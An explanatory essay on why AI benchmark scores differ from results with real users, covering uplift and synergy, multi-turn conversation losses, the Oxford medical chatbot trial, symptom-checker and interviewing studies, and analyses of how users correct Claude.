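# AI strengths and weaknesses that appear only with real people in the loop

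## What an automated test leaves out

Developers usually measure artificial intelligence systems with static benchmarks, which are automated tests in which a program gives the system a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores its output. No one responds to the system during the test. In most use of AI, people type half-formed requests, misread answers, object, change their minds and then act on what they think they have learned. Some of a system's strengths and weaknesses appear only when a person supplies its inputs, works beside it, plays against it or is changed by it.

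*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using large language models (the systems behind chatbots) with models working alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the models alone scored 0.605 and the novices using models scored 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the novices using models did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. Someone predicting the novices' scores from the models' scores would have guessed too high on LAB-Bench and too low on Humanity's Last Exam.

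### Scoring people and systems together

Standalone performance is what a system achieves when a tester gives it the whole task directly. Assisted performance is what a person achieves on the task while using the system. Uplift is assisted performance minus what comparable people achieve without the system. Synergy is assisted performance minus the higher of the person's and the system's solo scores.

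Suppose a person alone scores 50 out of 100, the system alone scores 80, and the two together score 70. Uplift is 70 − 50 = +20 and synergy is 70 − 80 = −10. The uplift is good news for someone who has to do the task personally, but a manager who could hand the whole task to the system should care more about the negative synergy. The loss is not inevitable. If the person and the system make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on only 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the questions, so a person who could always recognize the right answer when at least one of them had it would score 90.

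*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) defines synergy in terms of probabilities. Let X be the correct answer, H the person's own answer, A the system's own answer and F the final answer after they interact. Synergy requires both Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X). The first condition alone amounts to positive uplift.

The signs in the toy example match the average results in the literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern with mostly older kinds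 of AI. Results vary so much between studies that neither average predicts much about a particular application, and the second average comes only from the minority of experiments that tested the AI by itself.

Vaccaro and her co-authors call uplift "augmentation", and other writers use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations use the word for any gain in human performance from AI, others use it specifically for the help a system might give to people planning harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. Defining uplift as the subtraction above implies no view about harm, and the result can be negative.

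### The parts a person can play

The person's simplest role is to supply information. When a patient describes symptoms, the system has only the information the patient thinks to mention (the results of an Oxford medical trial, described in the next section, depend on this). The person may also correct the system's work and judge when it is good enough to use. In a shared task, the person is a partner whose next move the system has to anticipate. In a contest, the person is an opponent who can look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. The person can also be a bystander who never chose to use the system, such as a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot.

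Sometimes the outcome that matters is a change in the person using the AI. After a month with a chatbot, someone may hold a new belief or have stopped checking their own arithmetic. A static benchmark has some substitute for most of the other roles people play, such as a complete question in place of the informant and an answer key in place of the judge. But it has no substitute for a person whose beliefs or habits could change.

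### When an effect needs a live person

Part of the gap between a benchmark score and what users achieve can come from the test's answer format. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and collected answers from people alone, from two models alone, and from people chatting with one of the models. When the models had to reply with a single letter, their solo accuracy differed from the accuracy of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models answer in ordinary prose cut the difference to 10 points.

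A thought experiment helps separate such cases from the ones that matter here. It starts with an outcome observed with a real person, such as a user who asks a chatbot about a tax form and comes away with the wrong figure, and then replaces the user.

A tester can start by replaying a recorded conversation, sending the system the same user messages in the same order. If the wrong figure comes back, the messages alone were enough to produce it, and the tester could store them as a static benchmark, although a person had to write them first. If the error disappears, the user's later messages probably depended on replies that the system did not give this time. The error may also have disappeared by chance, since language models' output varies from run to run, so the tester should replay the recording several times.

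The next step is to add a simulated user, a program that plays the person's part and responds to what the system writes. This program is now usually a second language model. If an error reappears with the simulated user, it requires interaction but not a human. If the error does not reappear, either people do something that the program does not, or the program imitates them badly in some less interesting way. A separate section discusses how to tell these two explanations apart.

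The final check is to repeat the test with other people. An error that occurs with only one user mostly reflects that user, or how that user and the system have adapted to each other. But if the error recurs with person after person, and neither the recording nor the simulated user reproduces it, then it depends on interaction with live people in general.

That conclusion could change if someone builds a better simulated user. It also concerns reproducing an effect, which is easier than discovering one. After real users expose a failure, a programmer can add their behaviour to a simulation that would never have produced it otherwise. For changes in belief or habit, a simulation can at best predict the effect, because the change itself happens in a person.

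### Tasks revealed over several turns

Language models do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit than when the user states it all at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* without any people in the conversations, though it seems like a weakness that only messy human conversation could expose. They cut about 600 benchmark instructions into pieces. One asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, since he gains 12 an hour. In the cut-up version, the question comes first and the melting comes last. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned gets three hours, and that wrong answer stays in its context for the rest of the conversation.

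A small language model played the user. It held all the pieces of an instruction, revealed at most one per turn and rephrased each to fit the conversation. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by 39% on average. Splitting the instruction explained little of the drop, since models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. The models could still do the tasks, but less consistently. Their performance on good runs (the 90th percentile) dropped by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

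Newer models still show the effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same instructions in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found drops ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, with the older GPT-4o at 19.3. Much like the recording step of the thought experiment, they also replayed the simulated user's messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, with a gain of 0.223 on tasks that call software functions and a loss of 0.133 on coding. A model's earlier replies can therefore mislead it or can hold work it still needs. As Li and colleagues point out, a replay cannot capture how users would have adapted to different replies.

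Other recent evidence is harder to interpret. *SCB* (2026) ran the test in speech, and every commercial system scored 5 to 25 points lower with the pieces spread over turns than with the pieces joined. But one of them, GPT-4o Realtime, scored higher with the pieces spread over turns than on the original question. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups, but the automated judge had no access to evidence from earlier turns, which may account for some of the fall. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, but the later turns contain different questions, which may be harder.

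Researchers disagree about how these numbers would change with real people. Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the problem, because their simulated user never wanders off the subject and always supplies everything needed in the end. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulated user as unhelpfully passive, because it lets a wrong assumption stand where a person might object. Both descriptions are accurate, and only trials with people could show whether the simulation understates or overstates the problem on balance.

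Liu and colleagues go further and argue that bigger models or better training cannot close the gap by themselves, because users leave out information about what they want. This is a reasonable concern about real users who never mention a constraint, but it fits the benchmark poorly because the simulated user has supplied every piece of information by its last turn. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) give good reason to doubt the claim in that setting. They trained five small models to wait until they had enough information, then answer as they would have if they had received it all in one message. On school mathematics, this closed 75–100% of the gap, without any human conversation partner in the training.

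A scripted user is enough to reveal multi-turn degradation, and apparently enough to train much of it away. Tests with real people would show how large the effect is in ordinary use.

### Static and interactive versions of the same tasks

The second hard case involves assistants on wearable devices, which see what the wearer sees and tell the wearer what to do. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with one language model that gives instructions and another, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that plays the human who carries them out. A run succeeds if the objects end up in the right state, for instance with the pizza in the oven. There are 120 tasks, 20 in each of six families. Each also has a static version, in which the first-person recording stops just before the assistant has to respond and the model gets one short question.

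| Task family | Claude Fable 5.1, static | Claude Fable 5.1, interactive | GPT-5.6 Sol, static | GPT-5.6 Sol, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 45% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Planning | 65% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Accessibility | 65% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Decision | 70% | 85% | 70% | 70% |
| Prevention | 75% | 50% | 75% | 15% |
| Finding | 50% | 40% | 50% | 25% |

Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the twelve models in the interactive test, averages about 62% on the static questions and 41.7% on the interactive tasks. The gap doesn't measure the effect of interaction alone, because the static questions also require less. One static item shows a checklist for getting a room ready for visitors and asks what must happen first, while the interactive task is to get the room ready. An assistant that gives the right instruction nine times in ten will get through ten steps in a row only about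 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), even if interaction adds no difficulty of its own. Wang and colleagues found that success fell by about 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks in a family to the longest.

Decision tasks, such as choosing the cheaper of two suppliers, often come down to a single judgement. Fable 5.1 did better on these interactively, scoring 85% against 70%. The difference is three of the 20 tasks, so it may be luck. It could also be real, since the researchers saw assistants ask the simulated human to look around a room or turn a package over to show its label, which is impossible with a finished recording.

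They also had three real people play the human's role on 36 of the tasks. With Fable 5.1 as the assistant, the three completed 15, 16 and 15 tasks, against 13 for the simulated human. On individual tasks, the simulated human's results matched a given person's 84% of the time, about as often as two of the people matched each other (85%). Three people is a small sample, but these results suggest that the benchmark measures something that requires interaction, though not necessarily with a real person.

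The human's role was narrow, though. The simulated human was instructed to follow the assistant's guidance and not its own intentions, and it completed none of the tasks without an assistant, so uplift necessarily equals the assistant's success rate. The real participants took over that role inside the simulator. Their results provide little evidence about a wearer at home who half-listens or who thinks, sometimes rightly, that they know better.

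### Whose capability is it?

If a person and a system reach a result together, it is not obvious whose capability the result reveals. One way to make the question precise is to imagine many people each using many systems, and to write the score of person *j* with system *i* as

score = average + system*ᵢ* + person*ⱼ* + pair*ᵢⱼ*

The system term is what system *i* adds regardless of who uses it, and the person term is what person *j* adds regardless of the system. The pair term is whatever remains, such as the effect of a user phrasing questions in a way that one model handles well. If the pair term is small, testers can study systems and people separately and add up the results.

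The ChatBench data suggest that the accuracy of a person and a model working together can't be predicted well from how each does alone. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. With people using them, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if the users had first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes, and they gave both models vaguer questions than the benchmark did. When Chang and colleagues predicted joint accuracy on each question from the two solo accuracies, their predictions correlated with the real figures at only 0.55 to 0.63. Measurement noise explains some of the shortfall, but they estimate that noise alone would have left a correlation of around 0.9 between two measurements of the same thing.

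This still does not isolate the pair term, because each participant used only one of the two models. The novices' score of 0.278 on Humanity's Last Exam does not isolate it either. To tell whether that score is due to the models, the novices or the combination, someone would have to test the same novices with other models and the same models with other people.

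## Getting facts from the user and answers back

A person who asks a chatbot about a headache has to give it the right facts and then recognize a good answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, reports a randomized trial that measured how much goes wrong at each step. In the trial, 1,298 people in the UK acted as though they had fallen ill at home and had to decide what to do.

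### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each set of symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key. In one scenario from Bean and colleagues, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache. The answer key for this scenario includes meningitis, cluster headache and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Every scenario also contains irrelevant details, such as drinking habits, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

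The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and listed the conditions they thought relevant. A list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched the key.

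When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models scored below 34.5% on conditions and below 44.2% on the course of action. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. The groups did not differ measurably in their choice of action, and people in all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

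For naming conditions, then, uplift was roughly −14 percentage points and synergy was about −60. The negative uplift depends on the control group having been allowed to use other help. A chatbot might well help someone relying only on memory. But most people in the UK can search the web, so the comparison fits the choice they face.

### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers also searched the conversations for every condition the models had suggested to users. This gives a measurement at a stage between the full scenario and the user's final answer.

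| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |

Command R+ scored lowest of the three models on the full scenarios and highest in conversation. The conversation scores have margins of error of about six points, so its lead there may be due to chance. Still, nobody would have predicted from the results without users that its score would fall least.

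On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 68.6% of conversations. The success rate fell by 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the user's final answer. By this subtraction, about 44% of the loss happened before the user saw a relevant condition and about 56% afterwards.

The division assumes that every user who gave a right answer got it from the model. Some probably didn't, since nearly half of the control group's answers were right without a model. If one in ten of the users whose model never mentioned a relevant condition named one anyway, they would account for about 3 of the 34.5 points, and the loss after the conversation would grow from 34 points to 37. The earlier loss also shouldn't be blamed entirely on missing facts, because the researchers' own prompt asked the models for a list of conditions,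 whereas a user might only have asked whether to go to hospital.

The shares also don't show that the losses multiply. About 72% of the right answers from the full scenario carried over into the conversation, and about half of those reached the final answer. If users had described their symptoms perfectly but still kept only half of the right answers, they would have scored about 47% (0.949 × 0.5), about the same as the people who searched the web. If they had instead kept every right answer that appeared on their screens, they would have scored 68.6% without describing their symptoms any better.

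### Causes in the transcripts

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. The sample is small, so the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about a third to about 70%. The problem also appears outside medicine. ChatBench participants gave models vaguer questions than the benchmark did.

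Several users asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a reply about stress and little else. One user appears to have withheld facts to check the model's suggestions against them later.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

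A tester could check for that last kind of inconsistency without users by sending a model many rewordings of the same message. Testing how a model handles incomplete messages is harder. A static benchmark that supplies the whole case contains none, and a tester who wants to include them has to know what people leave out.

When a relevant condition did appear in the conversation, users had trouble telling it from the others. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Two users apparently judged the advice as they would a person's, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

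Shortening the list lowered the chance of scoring, because a single match was enough. Someone who kept 60% of the suggestions at random (1.33 out of 2.21) would keep a lone correct one about 60% of the time, which alone would reduce the models' 68.6% to about 41%. This calculation is crude because it treats every conversation as average, but it suggests that much of the later loss came from people trimming a list they had no way to judge. If so, a model could help by identifying which explanation fits best and explaining why, even if its medical knowledge stayed the same. In some conversations, users noticed a mistake and steered the model away from it.

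### Exam scores as a forecast

Developers commonly test medical chatbots on licensing exam questions before public release. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, the most widely used collection, choosing those that mentioned conditions in their answer key. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the matching questions with the success of people who used that model.

The model's exam score was higher than its users' success at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their success at choosing an action in 26 of the 30. The exam scores poorly predicted where people would do well or badly. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

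Noise may partly explain why this relationship is weak. Only six questions covered tinnitus and only ten covered subarachnoid haemorrhage, and on a six-question test one lucky guess raises the score by 17 points. Such noise could hide a real correlation, but it could not explain why the exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons on conditions. The researchers also had language models play the patient, but these simulations predicted people's results poorly too, for reasons a later section discusses.

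### Old models and imaginary illnesses

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now well behind the best available. Newer models would presumably do better on the full scenarios, but the tested models already scored 94.9% on naming conditions, which left little room to improve. Any large improvement for users would have to come from the conversation, for instance from models that ask for missing facts. Bean and colleagues left open whether benchmark progress would carry over to real users or widen the gap between benchmark scores and users' results.

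The other obvious objection is that nobody in the trial was ill. Participants earned £2.25 for making decisions about symptoms they had read about. They had no pain or fear to make them concentrate, and they couldn't know the answers to a model's questions about anything the scenario didn't cover. Real patients might concentrate harder and be able to answer more of those questions.

Real patients might also do worse than the participants, who had a written description of the problem in front of them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests usually begin after someone has turned a vague, played-down or misunderstood worry into a clear clinical problem. The Oxford scenarios avoid specialist language and include distractions, but someone had still done part of this work for the participants. A person with a real headache has to realize on their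 own that they should mention how suddenly it started.

### When someone else types in the symptoms

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a trial from Berlin, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. The participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home, then chose again after seeing a results screen from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Because the researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, the trial avoided the problem of incomplete messages, and participants only had to use the answer.

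Ada raised participants' accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT left it almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after). After reading ChatGPT's answer, participants recognized more of the emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%) but fewer of the home-treatment cases (8.1%, down from 16.3%). There were too few emergencies to rule out chance as the reason for that improvement. Of the 50 people who changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT's answer, 39 switched to more urgent care.

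Interviews with 24 other people, who used the systems themselves, suggest some reasons. One complained that ChatGPT's advice to see a doctor was "the kind of answer you would write in a guide", since it took no account of the symptoms already described. Participants liked Ada's estimates of how many people with the same symptoms had each condition. When people couldn't reconcile the possibilities, they tended to decide quickly to see a doctor. That is safe, but it makes a tool less useful for the many complaints that don't need a doctor.

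Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (about 70%) in an earlier evaluation, so its users came fairly close to the app's own accuracy. People can therefore use an app's advice without losing much of its accuracy, at least when they choose from three options and someone else enters the symptoms. It's unclear whether Ada's presentation or its advice made the difference, because the two systems differed in both.

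Users also have less to lose when judging urgency than when naming conditions, because the models' lead over them is smaller. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, language models working alone chose the right level of care in 57.8–76.0% of cases and laypeople in 47.3–62.4%.

### Systems that interview the user

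Doctors take a history rather than leaving patients to decide which facts matter, and a chatbot can do the same. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the researchers randomly assigned each person to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini.

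One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two worked through the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptom began, how severe it is and what makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions but had to continue the conversation for several turns before giving a final list. The researchers counted a success when the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a health professional.

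The versions with standard topics succeeded 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four did better than the version in which the user led. Breda and colleagues put the average advantage at 27.57%, but don't make clear whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. The user-led version would have scored about 59% if it is a relative increase and about 47% if it is percentage points. Either way, the improvement is large given that only the instructions changed and the underlying model stayed the same. Since the scripted and improvised interviews did about equally well, getting people to answer questions seems to matter more than finding clever ones.

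The chatbot was more accurate than doctors who wrote their own lists from the same transcripts without seeing its list. Its advantage was clearest in the conversations where the doctors lacked confidence in their lists. The doctors might have done better if they could have asked their own questions. But the result suggests that a model can infer a lot from a description with few details, and that it still benefits from asking for more.

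Only 1,228 participants reported a usable diagnosis, and these accuracy figures come from the 517 of them whose conversations doctors reviewed, about 4% of everyone in the study. Some people already had their diagnosis when they opened the chat and may have described their symptoms with it in mind. That would make diagnosis easier in every version, so it casts more doubt on the 77.5% figure than on the advantage of interviewing.

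In a smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE, an interviewing system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE tracks which information is still missing and chooses its questions accordingly. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarizes what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it, as a safeguard against the kind of misunderstanding found in the Oxford transcripts.

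The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after the appointment. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three suggestions in 75%. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the interviewing contributed. Each patient had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency, and had to use a computer rather than a phone. Their doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which could have made some final diagnoses more likely to match it.

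A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance. However, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which gives a slightly lower number of patients, reports that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the chats.

Another approach is to train the user. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,113 people in China to use a health chatbot either straight away or after watching video lessons of up to 30 seconds each. The lessons covered topics such as how to start and end a conversation with the chatbot. People who watched them had longer conversations and scored higher on awareness of their own health needs, which assessors judged from the conversations (an average of 2.95 against 2.34). The gain was twice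 as large for people aged 40 and over as for younger people (0.76 against 0.38), and smaller in the countryside than in cities. The trial shows that users can learn to get more out of a chatbot, but it gives no estimate of uplift because everyone in it used the chatbot.

### What patients take away

The SymptomAI and AMIE accuracy figures describe the system's list of possible diagnoses, so they are more comparable to the 68.6% of Oxford conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition than to the 34.5% of final answers that contained one. Even that comparison is loose, because the illnesses differed and a list of five has more chances to include the right one than the Oxford models' average of 2.21 suggestions.

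Other trials do ask patients about the outcome, but mostly about how they felt. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports a study in which people took their own health questions to an ordinary chatbot and to one designed to seek context. The context-seeking chatbot asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, against 8.0% for the ordinary one. It also kept its current answer visible in a separate column while it asked. People rated it as more helpful and, despite its questions, a more efficient way to get an answer.

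*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a similar result from a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. The trial compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better matched to each patient's circumstances and about as safe as the plain chatbot's. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared patients who used a chatbot before seeing a specialist with patients who did not, but its main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication.

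Feeling prepared has some value, especially when a doctor will see the patient soon afterwards. But it is weak evidence that the patient has understood the likely cause. The Oxford user, for example, was reassured by a confident tone. The newer trials give good reason to think that users leave out fewer facts when the AI interviews them. The Oxford figure is still the best available estimate of how often users fail to take away the AI's right answer, and it is discouraging. If users of SymptomAI's interviewing versions also retained only half of the right answers, fewer than 40% of them would end up with the right condition in mind.

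## How human correction and judgement change results

Participants in the Oxford trial got less information from the chatbots than the chatbots could have provided. In other settings, people get better results with a model than it achieves alone, because they divide up the work, notice mistakes and have the model fix them.

### Longer tasks in chat

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures that suggest a large effect of this kind. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of task at which Claude succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need without AI. They used a million conversations on Claude's chat website and a million exchanges through its programming interface, which other software uses to send Claude requests. The sample dates from November 2025, when most conversations used Claude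 Sonnet 4.5.

METR, a research organisation that tests models on a fixed set of software tasks, had estimated that the Claude model could handle tasks about 2 hours long. For the same model, Appel and colleagues estimated 3.5 hours through the programming interface and about 19 hours in chat. They suggest that chat users break a long task into smaller steps and correct Claude along the way.

A simple model gives an estimate of how much correction this would take. In the model, a task consists of equal steps, each with the same small chance of failure, and one unrepaired failure ruins the whole task. If the user catches and repairs half of the failures, Claude can get through about twice as many steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, or about ten times as many if the user catches 90%. To stretch 3.5 hours to 19, users would have to catch about 82% of failures (1 − 3.5/19). That seems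 high given how poorly the Oxford participants told good suggestions from bad, though people may judge work in their own field better than they judge a list of illnesses.

Other differences between the settings could explain much of the gap. METR assigns the tasks, whereas Claude's users choose their own and presumably avoid those they expect Claude to fail. METR's tasks also all involve software, while people use the chat website for many kinds of work, including coursework and contracts.

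Claude also read each transcript, estimated how long the task would have taken a person and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Appel and colleagues compared such judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and consider them right in direction but not exact. A model can't tell from a transcript whether the user's spreadsheet worked the next day. Claude had even less information about use through the programming interface, where each record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Some of the apparent benefit of conversation could therefore come from Claude seeing the whole conversation when it judged success.

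The 19-hour figure is also an extrapolation. On the programming interface, success fell from around 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, so the 50% point lies within the data. In chat, success fell so slowly that the researchers had to extend a straight line to find where it would reach 50%. Because the line is so shallow, small marking errors change the estimate a lot. As a rough illustration, chat tasks averaged 3.1 hours with a 67% success rate, and a straight line from there to 50% at 19 hours falls about 1.1 points per hour. If Claude had marked 5 points too generously throughout, the same slope would reach 50% at about 14 hours, and at 10 points too generous, it would do so at just under 10 hours.

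The direction of the difference is more believable than its size. Claude succeeded more often in chat than through the programming interface (67% against 49%), even though the chat tasks were longer on average (3.1 hours against 1.7). Measuring how much users contributed to that difference would require giving Claude the same tasks with and without them. The 19-hour figure also describes what Claude and users achieved together, not how much Claude added to what users could do alone. Claude estimated that users could have done 88% of the chat tasks without it, so for most tasks the gain was in time.

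### Users who know more

If users' corrections matter, more skilled users should get better results. In a follow-up on conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' success rate was about 5 percentage points higher. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when the researchers also controlled for the model, type of use and country. Longer-term users worked through tasks with Claude more often and were less likely to hand over a whole task.

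Longer-standing users may have learned to do this through practice. But early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have given up on Claude before Anthropic took its sample. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Its controls address the simplest alternative explanation, that longer-standing users bring easier tasks. To separate learning from these other explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

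Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies a stricter measure of success to about 400,000 sessions, held between October 2025 and April 2026, with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs software. A session counted as a verified success only if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

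The gap between novices and experts was wider in sessions that ran into trouble. Of these sessions, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of theirs without getting any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Understanding the problem seems to matter more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. An accountant who has never written a program can notice that a script handles month-end payments incorrectly.

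These results are somewhat circular because Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Some users may have looked like experts because their sessions went well. This is a less likely explanation for passing tests than for Claude's overall verdict, but a smooth session could still have raised both ratings.

### Friction and repair

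In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Stanford researchers Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) independently analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, using data supplied by Anthropic. They defined friction as anything in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards a goal, and found it in 49.7% of conversations.

The user alone caused the friction in 19.4% of the conversations with friction, nearly always by leaving something out. The model alone caused it in 38.6%, mostly by reaching the limits of what it could do (28.5%) and less often by making things up (8.3%). In the other 42.0%, an incomplete request led the model to misread what the user wanted. Incomplete requests therefore played a part in about 61% of these conversations, which fits what happened in the Oxford trial.

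Users took active steps to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Some kinds of step more often had a "productive" outcome, meaning that the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning.

| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Checked for a misunderstanding, for example with a clarifying question (all kinds) | 67.1% |
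| Repaired a misunderstanding directly (all kinds) | 61.8% |

Users did less well when they rephrased a request, which led to confusion, delay or failure 19.8% of the time. The difference between challenging and rephrasing may come from what the users already knew. Someone who challenges a model's reasoning has usually spotted a flaw in it, while someone who rephrases may have no idea what went wrong. The results therefore don't establish that people should challenge more and rephrase less.

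A language model read and labelled the conversations, which protected users' privacy but makes the figures hard to check. The researchers categorised users' responses to friction by hand, but they worked from the model's descriptions of them. While developing the labels, Shao and colleagues labelled ten public conversations by hand for each feature they wanted to measure and compared their labels with a Claude model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until the model labelled all of those conversations correctly. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 74%, because a labeller that accurate gets ten in a row right about 5% of the time. The 49.7% is therefore much less certain than a sample of a quarter of a million suggests.

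Transcripts also mostly show the errors that somebody noticed. If a model gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it, the conversation looks as if nothing went wrong.

### Telling when the system is right

Experiments with known right answers can count the errors that people miss, and they often show that adding a person makes the result worse. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. It pooled 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did relatively better at creating content. Combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

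*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a more recent field experiment on product development, similarly reports that AI mainly improved the quality of the ideas, while human judgement remained valuable for choosing among them.

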